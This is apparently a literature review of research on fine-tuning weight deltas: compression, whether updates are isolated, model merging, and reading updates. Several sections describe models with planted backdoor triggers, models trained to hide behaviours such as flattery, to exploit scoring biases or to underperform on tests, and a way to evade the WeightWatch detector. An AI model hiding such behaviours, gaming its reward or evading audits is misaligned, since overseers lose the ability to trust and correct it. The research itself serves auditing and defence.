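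### Large deltas and long reasoning

Early tests of delta compression used lightly tuned models. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested heavier training by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average absolute change per weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and existing compression methods did progressively worse.

This happens because the errors grow with the delta while the base weights stay the same size. If every change becomes four times bigger, so does every error. The methods still lose the same share of the delta, but the errors are larger relative to the rest of the model.

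Li, Song and colleagues then tested released models whose weights had changed by about 0.0024 on average. They class all of these as SFT models, including several trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. AIME 2024 is a hard mathematics competition, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. BitDelta uses 1 bit per weight in these tests, and the other two methods use 2.

| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe | D-QRELO |
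|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 7.8 | 45.6 | 8.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 0 | 44.2 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, MATH | 64.2 | 92.3 | 21.0 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, IFEval | 39.4 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 82.5 | 83.7 |

BitDelta kept less than 1% of the first model's improvement on AIME. In the third row, the compressed model scored 43 points below its own base. Compression can therefore both undo gains from training and damage abilities that the base model already had.

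D-QRELO reduces the damage by storing signs and a scale, as BitDelta does, and then adding a low-rank matrix that corrects the largest remaining errors. Across the five models in the main comparison, it lost 6% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Delta-CoMe lost 14% and BitDelta lost 56%, although BitDelta used half as many bits. Computing the low-rank matrix before the signs lost 9%.

Compression generally hurt performance more on harder problems, even within MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. Compressing only the earliest layers usually did more harm than compressing only later ones, and the normalisation layers were the most sensitive for their size.

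Compression probably does more harm when answers are long, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If compression added a 0.01% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it would ruin about 1% of 100-token answers but 63% of 10,000-token answers. The reasoning models could write up to 20,000 tokens per problem. However, the tests with long answers also had the hardest problems, so they don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

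### Similar scores, different behaviour

A compressed model can keep its benchmark scores and still lose something it learned in fine-tuning. To show this, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, took chat models that already refused many dangerous requests and trained them on 100 examples of harmful answers. They then compressed the delta with BitDelta, using the original chat model as the base.

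In another experiment, the training data paired harmful requests with answers that complied if the request ended in a particular nonsense phrase (the trigger), and with refusals otherwise. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. The last column shows how many answers to requests with the trigger scored at least 3 after the models had trained for five passes through the data.

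| Model | Harm score before tuning | After harmful tuning | After compression | Harmful answers with trigger, before → after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B Chat | 1.10 | 3.34 | 1.13 | 47% → 0% |
| Llama-2-13B Chat | 1.01 | 3.69 | 1.46 | 65% → 1% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 66% → 64% |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 1.88 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 76% → 16% |

In the Llama models, compression removed nearly all the harmful behaviour. It also weakened a harmless trigger that made the model begin its answer with a fixed sentence. That trigger's success rate fell from 95% to 9% in Llama-2-7B.

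Ordinary compression, which rounds the tuned weights themselves to fewer bits, had no such effect, and Llama-2-7B's harm score stayed at 3.34 or 3.35. BitDelta keeps the original chat model exact and puts all the error into the delta, while ordinary compression doesn't use the original model as a reference.

Compression isn't a dependable defence, although Liu, Sun and colleagues call the result a free lunch for security. In Mistral, it hardly affected the planted trigger, and the model still gave harmful answers to most direct requests. The researchers suggest that Mistral's safety behaviour was easier to break because it depends on a fixed system prompt, while the other models learned theirs through RLHF.

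They measured general ability with TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Training on the trigger data had raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 48.2% to 64.3%. The compressed model scored 59.2%, keeping about two thirds of that improvement while losing the trigger completely. Compression lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy only from 64.3% to 63.8%, while reducing how often the trigger worked from 76% to 16%. But Qwen2-7B had scored 63.9% before this training, so its TriviaQA score would have stayed about the same even if compression had erased the whole update.

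The lost behaviour was harmful in this case. But if a developer had fine-tuned a model to refuse dangerous requests, compressing that delta could weaken the refusals in the same way, and a test of factual knowledge might not detect the loss.

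## Whether an unrestricted update is already isolated

An update can be "isolated" in several senses, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Delta compression stores an update separately from its base model on disk, but this doesn't show that a sparse update is a separate component inside the model that someone could remove or combine with others.

### Four senses of isolation

| Sense | What it requires |
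|---|---|
| Separable | Subtracting the delta gives back the starting model |
| Local | Only a few weights or layers change |
| Independent | One can add the update beside other updates, or remove it, without disturbing them |
| Functionally confined | Behaviour changes only on the intended tasks |

Every update is separable if the developer keeps the starting weights. This is true of both dense SFT updates and sparse RL updates, so we can't infer anything about how training changed the model from separability alone.

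An update confined to a small part of a model's weights can still change its behavior on other tasks. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 2×2 matrix, and the input is always (1, 1) on an old task and (1, −1) on a new one.

| Update to the matrix | Entries changed | Effect on old task | Effect on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the top left, 0 elsewhere | 1 of 4 | adds (1, 0) | adds (1, 0) |
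| Both rows (0.5, −0.5) | 4 of 4 | none | adds (1, 1) |

The update with one changed entry disturbs the old task, while the dense one affects only the new task.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) extends this idea to a whole model. Suppose that, while the model processes a prompt, the update to each changed matrix maps every vector the matrix receives to zero. The first changed matrix then gives the same output as before, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on through the model. The final output is therefore the same, however many weights have changed.

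RL updates fall far short of this condition. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates in one GRPO model had 99.4% of full rank. At that rank, the update to a 4,096×4,096 matrix maps only about 25 independent directions to zero, and the activations from a prompt of several hundred tokens will normally span many more. The effects of RL can therefore be confined only approximately, if the unwanted changes are too small to matter.

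### The argument from sparsity

The argument that sparse updates are already isolated has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training changes only a few weights.
2. Those weights carry the new behaviour.
3. The model's other behaviour doesn't depend on them.
4. So the update is a detachable part of the model.

Mukherjee and colleagues nearly make this argument. They call the changed weights a subnetwork and suggest that RL may preserve existing abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights.

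Whether an update changes only a few weights depends on the number format. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) found that updates were sparse with bf16 weights but not with 32-bit weights, even though the models performed the same. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't show that an update is isolated.

### Whether a few weights carry the new behaviour

The changed weights trivially account for the new behaviour, because they are the only difference between the original and updated models. A more interesting claim is that a small subset of those changes would be enough to produce it.

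Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this with a method they call grafting:

1. Fine-tune a model on a task with every weight free to change.
2. Give each weight a score for whether to keep its tuned value, starting with a preference for the weights that moved furthest.
3. Adjust the scores for 100 steps to improve performance on the task, without changing the tuned values themselves.
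4. Build a new model that uses the tuned values for the selected weights and the original values for all others.

When RoBERTa-Base was fine-tuned on the larger training sets for 13 classification tasks, grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the graft kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

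The changes that grafting discarded had contributed little to accuracy, but they had evidently made the model overconfident. On QNLI, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10.2 points after fine-tuning and 1.0 after grafting.

Part of the skill may also come from the search for the weights. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million can encode up to about 125,000 bits, enough to store the labels of all the training examples several times over. Simply selecting the weights that had changed most worked much worse for grafts this small. So the grafts don't necessarily show where fine-tuning had put the skill.

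The result also depended on the optimiser. These models were trained with plain gradient descent, and when Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW on a single task, they found no small graft that performed well. They could find small grafts again when they penalised the total movement of the weights or trained on several tasks together. Most language models today are trained with AdamW and without such a penalty, so their skills may not be localised in this way.

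A successful graft shows only that a set of weights is sufficient for a skill. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, distinguishes keeping part of an update from removing it. If two groups of changed weights could each produce the same skill, keeping either group would preserve the skill, but removing either would have no effect because the other would still produce it.

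There is some similar evidence for RL. Yuan and colleagues compared their coding, tool-use and memory agents and identified the weights that only one agent had changed. For the coding agent, these were 6.3% of the changed weights, or about 0.2% of the model. Adding only one agent's unique changes to the base model substantially improved performance in that agent's domain and did almost no harm in the other two. Reducing the changes to a third of their size removed much of the benefit. The test covered only the three agents' domains, so it doesn't show that the changes were harmless elsewhere.

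### Whether other behaviour depends on the same weights

Fine-tuning normally adds no weights, so RL has to adjust weights the base model already used. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through every layer, and Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every matrix of every layer. The changed weights therefore help produce all the model's answers, including those on unrelated subjects.

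The delta can't do the task on its own, because the new behaviour also depends on the unchanged weights. Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside a graft to zero instead of restoring their original values. Without retraining, this destroyed the skill even when they kept 90% of the weights.

A model could still keep its other abilities if the adjustments hardly affected them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training dozens of models with SFT and GRPO on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

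RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones, while SFT reached similar performance only with substantially more forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in other abilities. These experiments used no KL penalty for RL, so its advantage didn't come from being explicitly penalized for diverging from the base model.

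The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs had moved from the base model's on the new task, measured by KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this more closely in a small network trained to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table gives the R² of a curve fitted to predict forgetting from each quantity.

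| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Size of the weight change (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Size of the weight change (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less closely, with an R² of 0.71.

Two further experiments suggest that the advantage comes from the answers the model learns to give, not from the RL algorithm or sparsity. In the small network, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the labels were the correct ones closest to the network's existing outputs. Simple RL that learned only from correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, trained on answers from other sources, behaved like ordinary SFT.

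So RL updates can be approximately confined without being local. But the evidence for confinement comes only from the benchmarks tested, and the compression experiments have shown that a model can lose a specific learned behaviour without much change in its general scores.

### Adding updates together

Researchers who combine models often call a weight delta a task vector. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) traces the idea to Ilharco and colleagues (2023), who added several deltas to one base model:

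θ = θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the task vectors and α is a scaling factor. If the updates were independent, the merged model would have both sets of abilities. TIES, a common refinement, drops the smallest changes and chooses one sign for each weight where the updates have opposite signs.

Wu and colleagues tested whether RLVR updates combine well by merging pairs of public models trained from the same base, mostly for mathematics. They compared each merged model's score with the average score of the two original models. The table gives their results for one pair of RLVR models and one pair of SFT models, all trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

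| Model | RLVR pair, GSM8K | RLVR pair, MATH | SFT pair, GSM8K | SFT pair, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Average of the parents | 89.1% | 76.3% | 86.5% | 58.5% |
| Simple average of the weights | 82.4% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7% | 54.3% | 92.0% | 71.3% |
| TIES | 74.9% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| DARE | 83.2% | 63.4% | 95.5% | 72.3% |

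Merging the SFT models helped, but merging the RLVR models produced a model that scored below the base model. Averaging two models halves each update wherever the other model is unchanged, which could explain losing part of the improvement. Halving can't easily explain a score below the base model's, so the combined changes seem to interfere with each other.

The benefit of merging SFT models is less general than these results suggest. On MATH, one SFT parent scored 45.5%, far below the base model, so merging mostly restored accuracy lost in fine-tuning. With 1.5-billion-weight models, every merging method left the SFT pair below its parents' average on MATH. Merged RLVR models of this size also scored below their parents, but stayed well above the base model's 33.9%.

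Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to RLVR updates being nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero). They argue that independent RL runs find separate, fragile shortcuts, while SFT models move towards shared regions. But unrelated updates are nearly orthogonal by default in a model with billions of weights, so a low cosine similarity isn't evidence of such shortcuts.

### Shared weights and unrelated directions

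Near-orthogonality is compatible with the finding that different RL runs change many of the same weights. An update mask records only which weights changed, while cosine similarity also depends on the direction and size of each change. For example, the updates (2, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1, −1) change the same four weights, yet their cosine similarity is zero.

In the table's RLVR pair, one model changed 14.3% of its weights and the other 23.3%. Both changed the same 11.5% of all weights, compared with about 3.3% expected if each model had changed a random set of weights. Much of this overlap may be due to rounding, since both runs started with the same small weights. The two runs moved 49% of the shared weights in opposite directions, close to the 50% expected if the directions were unrelated.

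McClendon found the same combination in two rank-16 LoRA adapters trained by RL on easier and harder agent tasks. They changed 65% of the same weights, moved 51.9% of those shared weights in the same direction, and had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. The overlap is expected because LoRA normally changes nearly every entry of the matrices it adapts. The similarity was small but real, since random adapters had a cosine similarity below 0.0001. Two checkpoints from the same run reached about 0.8.

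Orthogonal updates aren't necessarily independent. Suppose a model's output is w₁ × w₂, with both weights starting at 1. One update raises w₁ to 2 and another raises w₂ to 2. They change different weights, so their cosine similarity is zero. Each alone adds 1 to the output, but together they add 3. Language models have many layers that depend on one another in this way.

Conflicting directions don't explain all the failures either. Wu and colleagues merged the mathematics model DeepScaleR with the programming model DeepCoder. Both had changed 18.5% of the weights, and the changes went in the same direction for about 90% of these. Yet the standard merges scored 10% to 16% on HumanEval, compared with 33% and 37% for the two original models.

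Some of the loss may come from how the tests score answers. DeepCoder itself gets 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, and poor reasoning is an unlikely explanation. Either the figure is an error or the automatic scoring missed correct answers. Merging could also disrupt the format of answers more than it harms the reasoning.

### Repairing the merge

The repair that Wu and colleagues propose, SAR-Merging, treats conflicting changes separately:

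1. Find the weights that the two models moved in opposite directions.
2. Estimate how sensitive each model's outputs are to each of these weights, using a small set of example problems.
3. Where the changes conflict, keep the one from the more sensitive model. Elsewhere, add the two changes.
4. Randomly drop some of the smaller changes that only one model made, and scale up the rest to compensate.

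For the RLVR pair in the table, SAR-Merging reached 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, much better than the standard methods but below the parents' average. Its MATH score was slightly below the base model's. When SAR-Merging combined DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, it preserved more of the programming ability, and the merged model scored 30.9% on HumanEval.

When Wu and colleagues left out the sensitivity step, accuracy on MATH fell to 63.5%, so it matters which of two conflicting changes is kept. The method has to examine both models and test problems before combining the updates, which would be unnecessary if the updates were already independent.

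### Evidence that RL updates combine better

A more controlled experiment found the opposite result when comparing SFT with RL. *Enough is as good as a feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on mathematics, programming, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking, once with SFT and once with GRPO for each task, then merged the models in pairs. The table gives the average score on each model's own task before and after merging with TIES.

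| Task | SFT, before → after | RL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 → 56.8 | 64.6 → 63.3 |
| Programming | 60.5 → 58.0 | 65.6 → 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 → 47.5 | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 → 35.8 | 85.2 → 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 → 51.3 | 55.7 → 53.1 |

Merging lowered the RL models' scores by an average of 7%. The paper reports a 19% loss for SFT, but the loss calculated from the five scores in its table is about 23%. RL also lost less than SFT with two other RL algorithms and two other base models. But the RL models lost about a quarter of their score on logic puzzles after merging, so their updates weren't fully independent.

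Ren and colleagues attribute much of the difference to update size. For mathematics, the update norm was 6.50 with SFT, 2.36 with SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 with RL. Smaller updates are less likely to interfere, whether or not they are sparse.

In the two merging studies, Wu and colleagues mostly combined public models that different developers had trained for the same subject, while Ren and colleagues combined models trained for different tasks in one controlled setup. The controlled study is better evidence about SFT and RL themselves. But the failed merges of public models show that RL updates from different developers don't always combine safely.

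McClendon compared merging with training one model on both sets of tasks. On 168 test tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the base model completed 6.6%, the merged models 14.3% and 15.5%, and the jointly trained model 16.1%. The differences between the trained models were too small to distinguish from chance. On a finer measure, the share of checks passed within each task, the merged models scored 0.45 and 0.46, and the jointly trained model 0.54. Each model was trained only once, so this gap could partly reflect random variation between runs.

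### Removing an earlier update

Successive updates are a harder test of independence. Suppose a developer trains update A, then trains update B from the resulting model, and later wants to remove A. Subtracting A is easy, but the developer trained B for a model that already contained A, so B may depend on it.

In the two-weight example, suppose A raises w₁ from 1 to 2. Training then produces B, which raises w₂ from 1 to 3 so that the output is 6. Subtracting A returns w₁ to 1, so the output becomes 1 × 3 = 3 instead of 6.

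A direct test in a language model would subtract A and compare the result with a model trained only on B. The closest recent experiments are indirect evidence. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights had been edited to change a behaviour, such as refusing requests, and that were then fine-tuned. Across 20 runs, fine-tuning cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit in the weights, and 0.09% on average, yet the earlier behaviour could recover because other weight changes counteracted the edit's effect. Subtracting the edit after fine-tuning would leave those changes in place without the edit they had counteracted.

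Shared features also complicate subtraction when the aim is to make a model forget some of its training data. *Unmerge* (2026), which uses task arithmetic for this purpose, points out that a model retrained without the unwanted data would still respond to features that this data shares with the rest, so removing the whole response would remove too much. Its mathematical guarantees apply to each layer separately and don't account for how editing one layer changes the inputs to later ones.

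Such interference can accumulate over repeated edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) studies methods that update a model's factual knowledge through a series of small weight edits. When a method computes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, the overlapping changes add up and eventually damage the model's general abilities. Accounting for earlier edits reduces the overlap.

Panigrahi and colleagues achieved stronger isolation by enforcing it during both training and testing. They trained RoBERTa on QNLI, then on classifying news articles, then on judging whether film reviews were positive. Ordinary training reduced accuracy on QNLI from 88.0% to 67.5% by the end of the sequence. Their method let each new task change only a small region of weights that didn't overlap with the regions for earlier tasks. When testing a task, they also restored the original values of all weights outside the regions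 for that task and earlier ones, which removed the updates from later tasks. With this method, accuracy on QNLI was 86.5% at the end of the sequence.

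## Reading a compressed update

A developer may be able to remove an update cleanly without anyone knowing what it does. Programmers handle this problem in ordinary software by reading a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions. An equivalent for language models should list what changed, link each part of the change to a behaviour, and leave out nothing that matters.

An update can be small and still be hard to interpret. If reinforcement learning changes 20% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model, an exact list of the changes has 1.4 billion entries. Reading one entry per second would take 44 years, and most entries would mean little on their own because behaviour depends on many weights at once. TinyLoRA's 13 trained numbers fit on one line but are no easier to interpret. With a different random seed, it would take different numbers to produce the same behaviour.

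Ordinary LoRA adapters are ambiguous too, because infinitely many pairs of matrices A and B give the same update (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026). For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves their product unchanged. In *W2T*, Han and colleagues convert each adapter to a standard form, then train a network to predict its attributes and performance from the weights alone. This could help someone search a library of adapters, but it doesn't show which part of an update causes which behaviour.

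To establish that link, researchers have to remove or alter one part and check that the behaviour changes more than when they alter an unrelated part. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a released medical model, uses negative controls to test whether explanations based on parts of the update hold up.

### The strongest directions of a full delta

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for new behaviours in the delta's strongest singular directions. Their method, WeightWatch, works as follows:

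1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the tuned weights for two matrices, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the MLP.
2. Find the 20 strongest singular directions in the output of each delta.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the tuned model. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's activations.
4. Flag any later conversation that falls outside the recorded range.

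WeightWatch was tested on models with planted backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase is present. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that it flagged by the end of the model's answer. WeightWatch flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

| Trigger | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RL with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
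| Several phrases together | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Any one of several phrases | 66.7% | 93.3% | not tested |

Zhong and Raghunathan describe their results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7%. They attribute that figure to common trigger words such as "2024", but when they retrained the model with rarer triggers, it rose only to 69.7%. Detection also depended on how they planted the backdoor. With an earlier training set, which produced less coherent models, WeightWatch flagged only 56% and 73% of conversations in the bottom two rows for full fine-tuning.

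A simple calculation may explain why backdoors are easy to find this way. If a layer receives the same input vector v at every training step, each step adds a column vector times vᵀ to the weights, so the total update has rank 1 however long training lasts. Training on a fixed trigger resembles this case, so it may leave one strong direction. Broad training uses many different inputs, so it need not leave one.

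WeightWatch can also remove a direction from the activations while the model runs. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a model trained to produce nonsense in response to harmful requests. Removing the directions and making a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%, which is evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour. However, in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, removing the directions had little effect, even though the method flagged 91% of conversations about the books.

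They then audited three ordinary chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised, in at most ten words, the ten conversations most similar to it and the ten least similar. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had both the most emoji directions and the highest emoji use, but the counts for OLMo and Llama did not reflect the large difference in how often they used emoji.

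The resulting list was incomplete or, at best, hard to check. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the sampled OLMo training data, but none of the OLMo summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour, but the method could also have missed a change. Many labels were also vague. Depending on the model, 47% to 67% of the summaries included the word "multilingual".

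WeightWatch reads only two matrices per layer and 20 directions from each. It can't find a backdoor during an audit unless some of the conversations contain the trigger. Someone who knows the method could also evade it by reordering the model's internal dimensions, though this would make the delta suspiciously large.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The PPO models in the WeightWatch tests had planted backdoors, so they show little about ordinary RL. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined what RL changed in a model trained to reason about chess. The matrix that changed most had 89% of its energy in a single singular direction. This describes compactly where the change is, but it doesn't explain what the direction does.

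Other researchers compare activations instead of weights. A crosscoder learns one set of features that reconstructs the activations of two models, so researchers can look for features that are stronger in one of them. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) uses a crosscoder to trace tool use learned in RL to one feature. In one of its tests, though, the effect on tool use varied more than threefold between crosscoders trained with different settings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using crosscoders to look for unexpected differences before running other tests, and warns that they won't find every behaviour unique to a model.

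*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features whose association with reasoning was near zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end. It presents four of them whose strongest examples have a clear meaning, and argues that RL built these features from scratch.

Two runs with different random seeds produce different models, so a difference found in a single comparison may be due to chance rather than training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) therefore measures the variation between seeds and counts a difference from the base model only if it exceeds that variation. Its RL test covers only a light GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-weight model.

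Researchers can also describe an update by how it changes the model's outputs. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of models before and after RLVR and found large differences at only a few positions in each answer. Inserting a small fraction of the RL model's tokens into the base model's answers raised accuracy to the RL model's level. People can read a list of these tokens, but the list covers only the prompts that researchers tried.

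### Adapters trained to be small

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, made the update small before trying to interpret it. They used supervised training, not RL, to train a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
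| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

A rank-1 adapter is convenient to study because its row A reduces each matrix's input to one number, which sets how much of the column B is added to the output. The adapter produces 448 of these numbers for each token, one per adapted matrix. For each matrix, Ward and colleagues gave a language model the 64 passages where the number was strongest and asked what the passages had in common. The language model's answers identified a single clear meaning for 22% of the numbers, about the same rate as for individual neurons in the base model.

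They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the 448 numbers as a few active features chosen from about 2,000. The language model found a clear meaning for 62% of these features. Some were active on hesitation words such as "Hmm", and others on particular mathematical notation.

These labels describe when a feature is active, but not what it does. Ward and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by strengthening individual directions, but the results were inconclusive. An effect often appeared only above 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model tended to keep second-guessing itself. The labels also come only from training-set passages, so a feature might respond to something else in ordinary use.

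Even a complete explanation of this adapter wouldn't explain the fully fine-tuned model. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach similar scores by changing the weights in different ways.

### Training a model to describe its own update

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions about its own delta, so they don't have to interpret directions one by one. They make thousands of fine-tuned versions of a base model, each with a known change. They then train one additional LoRA, the interpreter, so that attaching it to any of these versions makes that version describe its own change. Finally, they test whether the interpreter also works on versions it wasn't trained on.

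In one experiment, each version had learned to mention a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the interpreter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. In a second experiment, each version had learned a news story, and the interpreter had to recover the headline. Another language model graded the interpreter's answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

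| Interpreter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each interpreter worked well on the kind of change it was trained on and was almost useless on the other. The topic interpreter also failed to recover the secret code. Even when Goel and colleagues trained it specifically for this, it got none of the 100 codes right in any of the five models they tested. They suggest that a model can produce a hidden behaviour more easily than it can infer the input that triggers it. An inspector could therefore learn that a model has a hidden tendency to discuss basketball but not when it will do so.

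The deltas in these two experiments came from small LoRAs. Goel and colleagues also applied interpreters trained on rank-1 LoRAs to fully fine-tuned models with hidden topics. Performance stayed high for Gemma3-4B. It fell for Qwen3-4B but stayed above the baseline. So some of the interpreters' ability carries over to deltas from full fine-tuning, at least for the same narrow kind of change.

In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended the method to a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a much wider range of behaviours. They also used DPO to discourage invented answers. They tested the method mainly on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and were further trained not to confess them. An automated investigator using the interpreter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best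 tool. But the investigator had ten guesses per model, so a person would still have to find out which guess was right.

The interpreter did less well on a model with many related behaviours, which had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. Over 100 questions, 16 of the biases were revealed with the interpreter and two without it, but the interpreter never revealed the model's overall aim of getting a high score. The interpreter reported deliberate underperformance on tests in 33.0% of its answers about models that did this and 15.8% of its answers about models that didn't, so a single report isn't strong evidence.

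### From planted behaviours to ordinary training

Most of these tests use models that researchers trained on one unusual behaviour, partly so that they would know the correct answer. The changes from this training may be much easier to find than the effects of ordinary post-training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five token positions. They converted these averages into related words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its activation differences yielded the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

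An automated investigator with this information identified the general purpose of fine-tuning in 91% of 33 narrowly trained models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, despite asking ten times as many questions. Specific details were harder to identify, and even the better-informed investigator scored at least 4 out of 5 on these details for only 30% of the models.

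Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along the average difference with the base model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models.

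The traces weakened when training was more varied. After Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the general purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left few traces or none. The method therefore works best on narrow fine-tuning, which developers of general-purpose models are least likely to do.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily a model can be interpreted also depends strongly on the method used to train a behaviour into it. *AuditBench* reports that models trained on synthetic documents about the behaviour can be especially easy to interpret. Interpretability tools can still work when the training data is more varied, though. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to explain activations directly, and reports that it did about as well as the method of Minder and colleagues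 on models whose training data was half ordinary chat.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects that nobody had deliberately trained in. They measured whether each of 213 publicly available fine-tuned models had become more or less willing to answer harmful requests in 13 categories, then trained interpreters to report these shifts. The interpreters worked to some extent on new models and new categories, especially when they received the fine-tuning adapter's output separately from the base model's.

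This is the best evidence that the approach extends beyond planted behaviours, but all 213 models used small adapters, and the reports concern average shifts in safety, not rare behaviours. Yoshida and colleagues also found that the final judgement of safer or riskier depended mainly on outputs from the base weights in late layers. The interpreters may therefore rely partly on general knowledge of what tends to change, as well as on the update itself.

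### The part that nobody reads

All these methods leave out part of the delta. Suppose an inspector reads a summary S of the delta ΔW and ignores the remainder R = ΔW − S. If the developer deploys the full model, that model includes R.

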